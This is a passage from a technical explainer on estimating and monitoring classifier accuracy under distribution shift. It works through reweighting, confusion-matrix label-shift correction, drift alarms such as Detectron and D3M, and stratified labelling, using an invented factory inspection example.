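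A third approach chooses weights so that the reweighted reference data match production on selected statistics. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) choose the most nearly equal weights that achieve this match. Matching only average brightness could miss a change in which half the factory's photographs became very dark and the other half very bright. For tabular data, Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each feature and the model's prediction into ten ranges and match the share of inputs in each range.

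### Large weights and inputs missing from the reference data

Weighting makes an accuracy estimate less precise because the estimate then depends heavily on the few items with large weights. The effective sample size roughly measures this loss. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the factory's weights, this is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 test photographs give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. The 95% confidence interval around 82% extends about 4.5 percentage points either side, compared with 1.9 for the original test figure. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 dim photographs.

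If only 10 of the 1,000 test photographs had been dim, each would have a weight of 50, and a single wrong prediction on one of them would lower the estimate by 5 percentage points. Teams often cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap can hide the shift. With a cap of 5, the 10 dim photographs would make up about 9% of the weighted total instead of 50%, and the estimate would be about 90% although the true accuracy was 82%.

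Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of input that is missing from the reference data. If 10% of the factory's photographs come from the new infrared camera and the reference data contain none of these, the correct weights average only 0.9 over the reference data, because those data represent only 90% of production. An average below 1 is therefore a sign of missing inputs, but many teams remove it by rescaling the weights to average 1, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments. The resulting estimate measures accuracy only on the ordinary photographs.

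### Recovering class proportions from the confusion matrix

Label shift requires a weight for each class instead of each kind of input. Lipton and colleagues calculate these weights from the classifier's predictions and its recognition rates on the reference data.

In the invented factory's test, 76% of all parts were sound and called sound, 6% were defective and called sound, 4% were sound and called defective, and 14% were defective and called defective. After the label shift, the classifier calls 62.5% of parts sound and 37.5% defective. If w_s and w_d are the weights for sound and defective parts, then

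0.76w_s + 0.06w_d = 0.625

0.04w_s + 0.14w_d = 0.375.

The solution is w_s = 0.625 and w_d = 2.5. Defective parts made up 20% of the test set, so they now make up 0.2 × 2.5 = 50% of production, the same share the two-class formula gave earlier. The reweighted accuracy is 0.76 × 0.625 + 0.14 × 2.5 = 82.5%, as expected.

With more classes, there is one equation for each, and solving them amounts to inverting the confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge a 1966 forerunner of this method in epidemiology, and Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, identifies it with "adjusted classify and count", a method from 2008.

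Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. With high probability, the squared error in the weights is at most

(C/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n/n + k log m/m),

where n and m are the numbers of reference and production inputs, k is the number of classes, ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of true weights, and C is a constant. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, is close to zero if the classifier can hardly tell some classes apart. More data reduce the error, but a classifier that confuses two classes needs far more of them.

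For the factory, with 1,000 test parts and a production window of 1,000, the 95% interval around the 82.5% estimate extends about 4.6 percentage points either side. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 70% recognition rate, which the developers measured on only 200 defective parts. Labelling more defective parts before release would narrow the interval more than enlarging the production window.

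The matrix has no inverse if the network never predicts one of the classes, which can happen when that class is rare. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a "soft" version that uses the network's average class probabilities instead of its predicted classes. These probabilities can still distinguish a rare class that never gets the highest probability. The team can also merge classes that the network confuses, but can't then estimate their separate shares.

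### How each correction fails under the wrong shift

The next table applies both corrections to the invented factory. The last row combines two earlier shifts, so half the photographs are dim, and the defect rate is 50% in both the dim photographs and the others.

| Shift | True accuracy | Weighting by brightness | Confusion-matrix correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dim photographs | 82% | 82% | 90% |
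| More defects | 82.5% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Stricter definition | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| More dim photographs and more defects | 70% | 82% | 85.4% |

Under covariate shift, the confusion-matrix correction fails because the recognition rates have changed. The classifier finds 75% of defects in ordinary photographs but only 25% in dim ones, so the share it finds overall falls from 70% to 50% when half the photographs are dim. The reject rate stays at 18%, so the correction detects no change. Neither method detects the stricter definition, for the reason given earlier.

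In the combined case, the factory could apply the confusion-matrix correction separately to dim photographs and to the others. This gives accuracies of 54.4% and 85.6%, which average to the correct 70%. In dim photographs, however, the classifier rejects 25% of defective parts and 16.25% of sound ones. Because these rates differ by only 8.75 points, an error of 2 points in the measured reject rate would change the estimated defective share in dim photographs by 23 points. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) develops a more general method for such cases, assuming that only the labels and a few features shift.

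An experiment in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows how much the assumption matters on real data. A logistic regression model, which is simpler than a neural network, classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Several methods used its outputs to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. In the label-shift experiment, that share differed by 50 percentage points between the training and test data. In the covariate-shift experiment, the model trained on reviews of electronics and classified reviews of books, with half the reviews positive in both. The figures are the methods' average errors in percentage points.

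| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Counting positive predictions | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Averaging predicted probabilities | 16.0 | 6.5 |
| Confusion-matrix correction | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| Expectation maximisation | 2.4 | 20.0 |

Expectation maximisation also assumes label shift. It adjusts each input's class probabilities to the current estimate of the class shares, averages them to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. This method was the best of the four under label shift and the worst under covariate shift, where even a simple count of predictions beat both corrections. These rankings are based on errors in the class share, and the resulting error in accuracy may be smaller. In the factory's formula, a 10-point error in the defective share changes estimated accuracy by 2.5 points.

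A team should also be careful about published successes. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) notes that most, if not all, of the favourable reports it reviews on the confusion-matrix method come from controlled tests with label shift, where the method's assumption holds by design.

Domain-classifier weights have the opposite weakness, giving worse estimates when the class proportions change. Amoukou and colleagues tested them on tabular data. They measured a model's error as the average gap between its predicted probability and the true label, on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimates of this error were off by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when only the inputs shifted, but by 0.098 to 0.249 when the researchers also changed the class proportions. Their own matching method was off by 0.007 to 0.014 in the first case and 0.031 to 0.064 in the second.

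### Changes in the population and faults in the data pipeline

The inputs can also look different because the software that prepares them has broken. Leest and colleagues separate such faults from changes in the population the data describe. Their example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. If subscribers listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them are likely to leave. Recorded activity also falls if the software fails to match subscribers to their listening records and enters zeros instead, but those subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

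The researchers simulated both changes and compared importance weighting with optimal transport as ways of estimating the model's F1 score. The optimal transport method paired each production record with a reference record and copied the reference record's label, assuming that the shift had altered the recorded features but not the outcomes. The table gives the average absolute error in estimated F1.

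| Change | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity replaced by zeros for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting fails after the fault because reference subscribers with zero activity were inactive, and many of them left. The method gives them large weights to match the many zeros in production, most of which now belong to active listeners. Optimal transport fails after the change in behaviour because it gives less active subscribers the labels of people who were more active and less likely to leave. When both changes happened, assuming F1 was unchanged gave a better estimate than either method.

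Leest and colleagues instead reproduce both changes on the labelled reference data:

1. Check the pipeline's own records for faults, such as failed matches between tables or activity data that are several days old.
2. Introduce the same faults into the reference data at the rate seen in production, and fill in any missing values as the pipeline would.
3. Weight the reference records to match the current population, using only features or records that the faults have not affected.
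4. Run the model on the altered records and score its new predictions against the known labels, using the weights.

Ordinary importance weighting reuses the model's old predictions, but this method generates new ones, so it can measure how accurately the model classifies damaged inputs. If a software update changed the contrast of a factory's photographs, the factory could similarly run the 1,000 test photographs through the updated software and classify them again.

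The team can then repeat the calculation with one fault repaired to estimate how much that repair would improve accuracy. In an example with several faults at once, one failed match affected a substantial share of records in the sixth week, but fixing it would have improved accuracy only a little. Correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped most.

The main experiments used twelve public datasets and data on churn, taxi trips and loan defaults, all in tables. The researchers tested linear models, LightGBM (a method based on decision trees) and multilayer perceptrons (basic neural networks). They simulated the faults on top of real differences between populations. With missing-data faults, the average error in estimated accuracy on the twelve datasets was 1.70 points when they reproduced both changes, 2.55 with importance weighting and 3.38 when they assumed no change. For churn,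 the errors were 2.95, 4.87 and 13.45 points.

Reproducing both changes was usually best, but for the F1 score on loan defaults it gave an error of 3.39 points, compared with 2.90 for assuming no change. The results are averaged over the three types of model, so they don't show how well the method works for neural networks alone. None of the models classified images.

The main experiments also assumed that the team had correctly identified every fault. The error was larger when the researchers left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified. In the twelve-week churn illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled. Something other than the simulated faults caused that fall, and the weights didn't capture it.

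### Checks before relying on a reweighted figure

A team should check the pipeline first, because weights computed from damaged inputs can make the estimate worse than the original test figure. It should then look for inputs that the reference data lack. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton use a domain classifier to find the inputs it most confidently assigns to production. If the factory's list of such inputs were full of infrared photographs and the reference data had none, inspectors would know that the weights couldn't account for them. Labelling some of these inputs would also show whether the network makes more mistakes on them, though accuracy on such an unusual group is not an estimate of overall accuracy.

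The weights also need checking. The team should report the effective sample size with the estimate and check how much the estimate changes under different caps on the weights. If a few items largely determine the estimate, the team needs more labelled examples like them. A negative class weight is another warning sign. In the factory, it would mean a reject rate below 5% or above 70%. Sampling error could explain only a small negative weight.

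The weighted reference data should resemble the production data in ways that the team did not use to choose the weights. Lipton and colleagues propose a statistical test for this under label shift. A simple version is to compare the share of dim photographs in the two datasets, the same measure that revealed the weakened lamp earlier.

Another way to check the label-shift assumption is to repeat the confusion-matrix correction with a different classifier. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) explains that every suitable classifier should give the same class shares under label shift. If the correction gives a defect rate of 20% with one network and 35% with another, and sampling error can't explain the difference, the assumption is probably wrong, though agreement wouldn't prove it right.

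None of these checks would reveal that the customer had adopted a stricter definition without announcing it, so before using the estimate, the factory should also ask the customer whether the specification has changed.

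## Setting alarms on a batch of unlabelled inputs

An alarm is a yes-or-no decision about one production window. It can be useful even where an accuracy estimate is too rough to rely on, because the team only has to recognise that something has changed. Setting one up takes four steps:

1. Choose a statistic that needs no labels, such as the share of parts the classifier calls defective.
2. Compute it on many windows of reference data to find its normal range.
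3. Set a threshold that only a small share of these windows exceed, often 5%.
4. Compute the statistic on the production window and raise an alarm if it is beyond the threshold.

The invented factory's classifier normally labels 18% of parts defective. In a window of 200 parts, this share has a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82/200), or 2.7 percentage points. It therefore lies between about 12.7% and 23.3% in 95% of normal windows. After the label shift, the share rises to 37.5%, about 7 standard errors above normal, so an alarm is practically certain.

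The 5% is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, so a benign shift can set off the alarm more often than that.

### Tests on predicted classes and input features

With several classes, a team can compare all the predicted shares at once using a chi-squared test. For each class, the team squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. In the factory's window of 200, the classifier would normally call 36 parts defective and 164 sound, but now it calls 75 defective and 125 sound. The statistic is 39²/36 + 39²/164 = 51.5, well above 3.84, which only 5% of normal windows exceed.

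This test misses the weakened lamp, but a test on the photographs' brightness would catch it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 10% of reference photographs and 50% of production photographs are darker than some level, the largest gap is at least 0.40.

A photograph has thousands of pixels, and testing each at the 5% level would produce hundreds of false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 10,000 pixels, an alarm on any one of them would require evidence at the 0.0005% level. Teams therefore usually reduce each input to a few numbers before testing.

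In 2019, Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on two image collections, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and missing classes, and tested windows of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level. The table shows the percentage of shifts that four of the methods detected.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
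|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3 | 26 | 41 | 54 | 72 |
| Predicted classes | 3 | 12 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Softmax probabilities | 19 | 47 | 51 | 70 | 79 |
| Output of a domain classifier | 1 | 11 | 28 | 51 | 67 |

Testing each class's softmax probability separately, with the Bonferroni correction, worked best overall. This is convenient because a deployed classifier already computes these probabilities. The result was somewhat surprising, because the theory behind the method assumes label shift, while most of the simulated shifts changed the images themselves.

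Detection was much harder when few inputs had changed. With 50 images, the softmax test detected 61% of shifts that affected every image but only 24% of those that affected a tenth of the images. It detected a partly missing class in only 7% of cases with 200 images, and in 70% with 10,000.

Tests on features are most useful when the features represent something staff can investigate. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, used monitoring without labels to detect shifts in demographics, hospital type, admission source and important laboratory tests. A hospital can investigate a change in a laboratory test more easily than a change in the 40th component of an image representation.

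### Alarms on confidence

A fall in the network's confidence is a more direct sign of errors than a change in pixels. In the invented factory, average confidence is 90% on the reference data, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points for a window of 200 photographs. When vibration blurs the photographs, average confidence falls to 82%, about 10 standard errors below normal.

Under the new coating, however, average confidence rises to about 92% while accuracy falls. An alarm that reacts only to falling confidence is then less likely to go off than before the change. Setting thresholds for both rises and falls in confidence helps, although an unexplained rise can also mean the inputs have become easier.

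Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, base an alarm on selective prediction, in which a network declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The share of inputs it would answer is called its coverage. Their detector works as follows:

1. On reference data, find ten confidence thresholds that give coverages spread between 10% and just under 100%.
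2. For each threshold, calculate a lower bound on the true coverage that holds with 99% probability.
3. In a production window, measure coverage at each threshold and average the shortfalls below the bounds, counting zero where there is no shortfall.
4. Use a t-test to decide whether the average shortfall is too large to be chance, and if so, raise an alarm.

With a threshold of 0.70, the factory's coverage is 90% on reference data, 80% on the blurred photographs and 95% under the new coating. The detector responds only to drops in coverage, so it would miss the new coating however large the window.

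Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with three networks and with shifts such as noise, rotation and deliberately misleading images. They measured AUROC, here the probability that a shifted window gets a higher alarm score than a normal one. On one of the networks, ResNet50, the method scored 95% with windows of 50 images, compared with 87% for the softmax test that had done best in 2019. The older test matched it when windows had 500 or more images.

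The new detector is also much faster, because it stores only ten thresholds and bounds, while the softmax test goes through the reference data at every check. In a simulation with a million reference images, one check took about 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the softmax test. The t-test treats the ten results for each image as separate observations, although they are closely related. A team would therefore do better to set the alarm threshold using some reference windows and confirm the false alarm rate on others.

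### Statistical significance and harm

In a window of 100,000 parts, the share called defective has a standard error of only 0.12 points. If the share rises from 18.0% to 18.5%, it is 4 standard errors above normal, and the alarm goes off. But under label shift, that rise means the true share of defective parts has gone from 20% to 20.8% and accuracy has fallen by 0.2 points, far less than the factory's 5-point tolerance. Statistical significance measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the harm it does, and with enough inputs almost any change becomes significant.

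With large windows, a small error in the reference share can also cause false alarms. The factory measured the 18% on 1,000 test parts, so it has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the normal share were 19.2% and the factory treated 18% as exact, nearly every window of 100,000 would raise an alarm. The factory could measure the normal share more precisely on photographs from a period of known good performance, without labelling each one.

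Significant but harmless shifts also occur in real data. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests detected the change, but accuracy hardly fell. They even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, whose data include X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared, likewise concludes that a model's performance is a poor proxy for drift in its inputs.

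*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts. The models were prior-fitted networks, which read a table of labelled examples along with each new case and need no retraining for a new task. In an income dataset, the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm in practically every window. A detector based on input similarity flagged at least 91% of windows in six of the seven harmful shifts. It also flagged practically every window in five of the seven benign ones, so its high detection rate is poor evidence that it can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

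A team can instead test whether a change is larger than it can tolerate. Under label shift, the factory's accuracy falls to its 85% minimum when the classifier calls 31% of parts defective. The factory could raise an alarm only if the share is significantly above 31%, which means about 36% or more in a window of 200 parts. This rule would not flag the move to 18.5%. It would catch the move to 37.5% only about six times in ten with 200 parts, but more than 99% of the time with 1,000.

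*Suitability Filter* (2025) combines several signals to estimate whether each prediction is correct, then applies a non-inferiority test. This test starts from the opposite presumption, that accuracy has fallen by more than a stated margin, and keeps it until the data show otherwise. For the factory, this would mean accepting a window of 200 parts only if the classifier called about 25% or fewer defective. Between 25% and 36%, the window is too small to show whether accuracy has fallen by more than the margin.

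Both rules depend on how the statistic relates to accuracy. The 31% limit comes from the label-shift formula, so it doesn't protect against a drop in accuracy caused by the weakened lamp.

### Detectron: training classifiers to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method meant to detect only changes that the deployed model may not be able to handle. Detectron trains new classifiers to stay accurate on the training data while giving different answers from the deployed model on as many production inputs as possible. A classifier can do this with little loss of accuracy on the training data if the production inputs are unfamiliar, but if they resemble the training data, changing its answers on them also causes mistakes on similar training examples.

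The training objective gives each contradiction a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of inputs in the window. With 50 inputs, contradicting the model on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than getting one more training example right. Detectron trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the inputs that the earlier ones did not contradict. Its statistic is the share of the window that at least one classifier contradicts. Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on 100 windows of unseen reference data and set the threshold at the value that the statistic exceeds in 5% of them.

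Detectron needs the original training data and must train new classifiers for every window it checks. Its supporting theorem shows that extra disagreement, if frequent enough, implies covariate shift, but it doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. All three of its main test datasets contained harmful shifts, so the results measure how well it detects harmful shifts but not how well it ignores harmless ones.

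### D3M: sampling disagreement without retraining

D3M, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids both the retraining and the need to keep the training data. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** Give the network a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over the class scores instead of one fixed set. The network's prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
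2. **Calibrate.** Take a window of reference inputs and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the distribution. Record the largest share of inputs on which any set differs from the network's own predictions. Repeat this for 1,000 windows.
3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for a production window, and raise an alarm if it reaches the level that only a chosen share of the reference windows exceeded.

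The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised two-class version of D3M that searches every classifier that is accurate enough on the original data, whereas D3M itself only samples alternative classifiers. The analysis also assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, so D3M does not protect against the customer's stricter definition of a defect.

Even then, the guarantees concern disagreement more than accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues show that a loss of accuracy implies extra disagreement for some suitable classifier. To prove the reverse, they require disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. But a disagreement rate is the probability of the set of inputs on which two classifiers differ, so it can't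 rise by more than this distance. The condition therefore can't hold once the inputs have shifted, and only experiments can show how often extra disagreement means lower accuracy.

The method can also miss harmful shifts if the deployed network is not accurate enough. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of the factory's reference parts can disagree on up to 20% of them. If acceptable alternatives already disagree this often, a harmful shift that causes 20% disagreement in production looks normal. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M's detection rate is then of the same order as its false alarm rate, however many inputs it checks.

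The table compares D3M with Detectron and the softmax test. Each cell gives the percentage of windows with harmful shifts that the method detected from 10, 20 and 50 inputs. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set described earlier. The heart disease data come from patients in several countries.

| Method and intended false alarm rate | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-10.1 | Heart disease |
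|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax test, 5% | 16, 38, 87 | 7, 5, 12 | 13, 22, 46 |
| Detectron, 5% | 97, 100, 96 | 37, 54, 83 | 24, 57, 82 |
| D3M, 10% | 89, 93, 99 | 40, 45, 74 | 38, 25, 69 |

D3M was allowed twice as many false alarms as the other methods, which makes its results look better by comparison. Its developers also chose settings that gave high detection rates on these known shifts, and counted only training runs whose false alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%. A team can apply the same false alarm check to its own network, but it can't tune the settings on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

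Results also varied greatly between training runs. On the heart disease data, with windows of 20 inputs, the detection rate averaged 25% with a standard deviation of 28 points, so one trained monitor might miss nearly every shifted window while another detects half of them. D3M therefore seems a poor choice for very small windows. With 200 inputs, the average was at least 99% on all three datasets and the variation nearly disappeared.

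Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a network that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained the network on older records and monitored it on successive half-years through 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M, set to an intended false alarm rate of 5%, raised few false alarms, while other detectors raised more. In another test, they trained the network on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients over 85. Performance fell, and all the methods detected the change. These tests are better evidence than the image tests were that D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, but they cover only one collection of records and one prediction task.

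### Why some benign shifts still raise alarms

*When to Trust a PFN* applies a similar idea to prior-fitted networks. Its monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict the network's original predictions on a production window while staying correct on a labelled reference set. If the window is familiar, these aims conflict and the network does worse on the reference set, so CALD raises an alarm when this decline is unusually small.

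With one of the two networks tested, CALD raised an alarm in at least 99% of windows for six of the seven harmful shifts and in 71% for the other. It raised no alarm in at least 76% of windows for four of the seven benign shifts. None of the 15 older detectors balanced detection and false alarms as well. For two other benign shifts, CALD raised an alarm in almost every window. Accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points in one of these, so a team with a tolerance of 4 points would have wanted the alarm, but it had risen by 2.3 points in the other.

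*When to Trust a PFN* gives a general reason for such mistakes. If the labelling rule is fixed, accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the network makes errors. A monitor that compares inputs or their internal representations also reacts to movement elsewhere, because it can't locate the errors without labels. If the factory switched from large brackets to small ones that the classifier handles equally well, the monitor could raise an alarm even though accuracy had not changed.

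### Choosing the window and the threshold

A team can work out the window length from the smallest harmful change it wants to catch. Suppose the factory wants a 90% chance of detecting a label shift that brings accuracy down to 85%, with a 5% false alarm rate when nothing has changed. The share called defective would then move from 18% to 31%, so the required number of parts is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82) + 1.28 × √(0.31 × 0.69))/(0.31 − 0.18)]²,

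or about 107. The alarm would go off at around 25%, so it would also go off about half the time when accuracy had fallen only to 87%.

A longer window makes the statistic more precise but delays the alarm. If the label shift began at the start of a window, the classifier would pass about 30 defective parts by the end of a 200-part window and about 15,000 by the end of a 100,000-part one. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally improved detection, but the size of the improvement depended on the detector, the network and the shift. One test was reliable even with the smallest windows. A team should therefore treat published window sizes only as a starting point and try several sizes on its own past shifts.

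The threshold should come from reference windows that follow the order of production, because random samples from a pooled reference set hide normal variation between days. Suppose the factory alternates between suppliers, and the expected share of parts called defective varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points while accuracy stays within tolerance. A threshold based on random samples of 1,000 parts would allow only 2.4 points either side of 18%, so nearly half of all normal days would raise an alarm.

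*When to Trust a PFN* proves that with K reference windows, the false alarm rate is at most the intended rate plus 1/(K + 1), provided that normal production windows are interchangeable with the reference windows. With 50 reference windows and an intended rate of 5%, the limit is about 7%. Even a rate of exactly 5% means a false alarm in about one of every 20 normal windows, so daily checks need a further correction for repeated testing.

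### Gradual changes and small groups

An alarm that compares each window with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Suppose label shift raises the share of the factory's parts called defective by half a point a week. With 1,000 parts in each window, the difference between consecutive weeks has a standard error of 1.7 points, so each weekly rise looks like noise. After 26 weeks the share is 31% and accuracy has fallen to 85%, probably without any alarm that points to the decline.

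If the factory instead compared every window with the original 18%, the share would cross the threshold of 20.4% after about five weeks, when accuracy was still 89%. But a fixed reference becomes outdated as benign changes accumulate. The factory should replace the reference only after checking on labelled inputs that accuracy is still acceptable, or it may build a decline into the new reference.

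Averages over a whole window can also hide a serious problem in a small group. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, warns that stable overall figures can conceal drift among vulnerable patients. Suppose 2% of the factory's parts are small brackets, and a change in their finish makes the classifier call 60% of them defective instead of 18%. If 20% are actually defective, as before, the classifier is wrong on at least 40% of the brackets. Yet the overall share called defective rises only from 18% to 18.8%, an increase of less than one standard error for a window of 1,000 parts.

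The factory can catch this by monitoring the brackets separately. An alarm set to go off at 7 or more rejections among the 20 brackets in such a window has a false alarm rate of about 5% and would catch the change more than 99% of the time. If the factory monitored 50 groups with alarms like this, it would get two or three false alarms per window. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 11 rejections, which lowers the chance of catching the change to about 76%.

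To monitor groups separately, the team must know which groups matter and record which group each input belongs to. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) points out that hospitals often don't measure the relevant characteristics. A check for unusual individual images can't detect an increase in patients of a familiar but unrecorded kind, because no single image looks unusual. A test that compares whole windows of images can detect the increase if the group is large enough to change the window's statistics.

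## Labelling a sample of production inputs

Labels can reveal changes that no alarm on unlabelled data detects, such as the unannounced stricter definition of a defect, as long as the labellers apply the new definition. The invented factory can label only some of its parts, and its choice of sample affects how precisely it can estimate accuracy and how many errors it finds for retraining. The calculations below assume that the labels are correct.

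### How many labels a random sample needs

In a simple random sample, every input in the production window has the same chance of selection. The share of correct predictions in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of operational accuracy, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If the factory's accuracy has fallen to 82%, the standard error with 200 labels is √(0.82 × 0.18/200), or 2.72 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±5.3 points. With 400 labels, the interval is about ±3.8 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 1,420 labels, and ±1 point takes about 5,670.

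Whether 200 labels are enough depends on what the factory wants to find out. If it investigates whenever sample accuracy is below 86.5%, it will do so only about 5% of the time when true accuracy is 90%, and about 95% of the time when true accuracy is 82%. But to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that accuracy is below the 85% minimum when it is really 82%, the factory needs about 920 labels.

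The size of the window hardly affects the standard error unless the sample is a large part of the window, so a window of a million parts needs about as many labels as one of 10,000. Sampling n of N inputs without repeats multiplies the variance by (N − n)/(N − 1). For 200 labels, this reduces the standard error to 2.69 points in a window of 10,000 parts and to 2.43 points in a window of 1,000.

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 20% of parts are defective, 200 labels include about 40 defective parts, and if the network recognises 70% of them, that rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Errors are also rare in a very accurate network. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) tested a digit classifier with 99.05% accuracy and found no errors in 18 of 30 small random samples, so each of those samples gave an estimated accuracy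 of 100%. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. If the network makes no errors on n labelled inputs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1.5% for 200 labels.

### Labelling more of the uncertain inputs

Even when confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy, it can help a team decide which inputs to label. Suppose the factory's window has 10,000 parts. The network has low confidence on 2,000 of them and is wrong on 50% of these. It has high confidence on the other 8,000 and is wrong on 10% of those. It therefore makes 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 errors, an error rate of 18%.

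If inspectors label 100 parts from each group, they should find about 50 errors among the low-confidence parts and 10 among the high-confidence parts. The raw error rate is 60/200 = 30%, which is far too high because half the sample comes from a group that makes up only a fifth of production. Weighting each labelled part by the number of parts it represents removes this bias. Each labelled low-confidence part represents 2,000/100 = 20 parts, and each high-confidence part represents 8,000/100 = 80. The estimated number of errors is then 50 × 20 + 10 × 80 = 1,800 out of 10,000 parts, which gives the correct rate of 18%.

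This is stratified sampling, in which a team divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If group h makes up a share W_h of production inputs and its sample has error rate e_h, the estimated overall error rate is the sum of W_h × e_h. The variance of this estimate is the sum of W_h² × e_h(1 − e_h)/n_h, where n_h is the number of labels in group h. The table compares ways of dividing 200 labels among the groups in the example.

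| Invented factory, 200 labels | Low-confidence parts | High-confidence parts | Errors found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 160 | 36 | 2.72 points |
| Proportional split | 40 | 160 | 36 | 2.47 points |
| Best split | 59 | 141 | 44 | 2.40 points |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 60 | 2.60 points |

The proportional split improves on simple random sampling because it fixes the number of parts drawn from each group. A random sample might happen to contain 50 low-confidence parts, which would make the error rate look too high. The benefit depends on how much accuracy differs between groups. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) points out that if accuracy is the same in every group, a proportional split is no more precise than a random sample.

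The best split, known as Neyman allocation, gives more labels to groups that are large or have an error rate near 50%, where outcomes vary most. Each group's number of labels is proportional to W_h × √(e_h(1 − e_h)), where W_h is the group's share of inputs and e_h is its error rate. This product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the low-confidence parts and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the others, so they get 59 and 141 of the 200 labels.

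The equal split finds the most errors but is less precise than the proportional one. It measures the small group very well, but it takes labels from the large group, where an inaccuracy in the estimated rate counts four times as much. An equal split would be best only if the two products were equal, which here would require 37.5% of parts to have low confidence.

Even the best split helps only modestly in this example. Its 200 labels are about as informative as 255 random ones.

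### Forming the groups

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested stratified sampling on a CLIP image model across many classification tasks. They used either the model itself or a stronger one to estimate the probability that the model's answer for each image was correct, then sorted the images into ten groups by that probability. This generally worked better than grouping images by the model's internal representation of them.

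To reach a given precision, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth as many on a set of car photographs, but no fewer on a third dataset. To reduce the number of labels tenfold, the groups must account for 90% of the variation in whether predictions are correct, and the two groups in the factory example account for only 17%.

Neyman allocation requires the team to guess each group's error rate before labelling it, and a wrong guess can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the factory's network is so confident about the 8,000 parts that the factory expects an error rate of 0.5% among them, when the true rate is 10%. It would then label 128 low-confidence parts and only 72 of the 8,000. The weighted estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 2.96 points, larger than that of a simple random sample. Fogliato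 and colleagues saw this on one of their datasets, where the method assigned too few labels to images on which the model was nearly certain.

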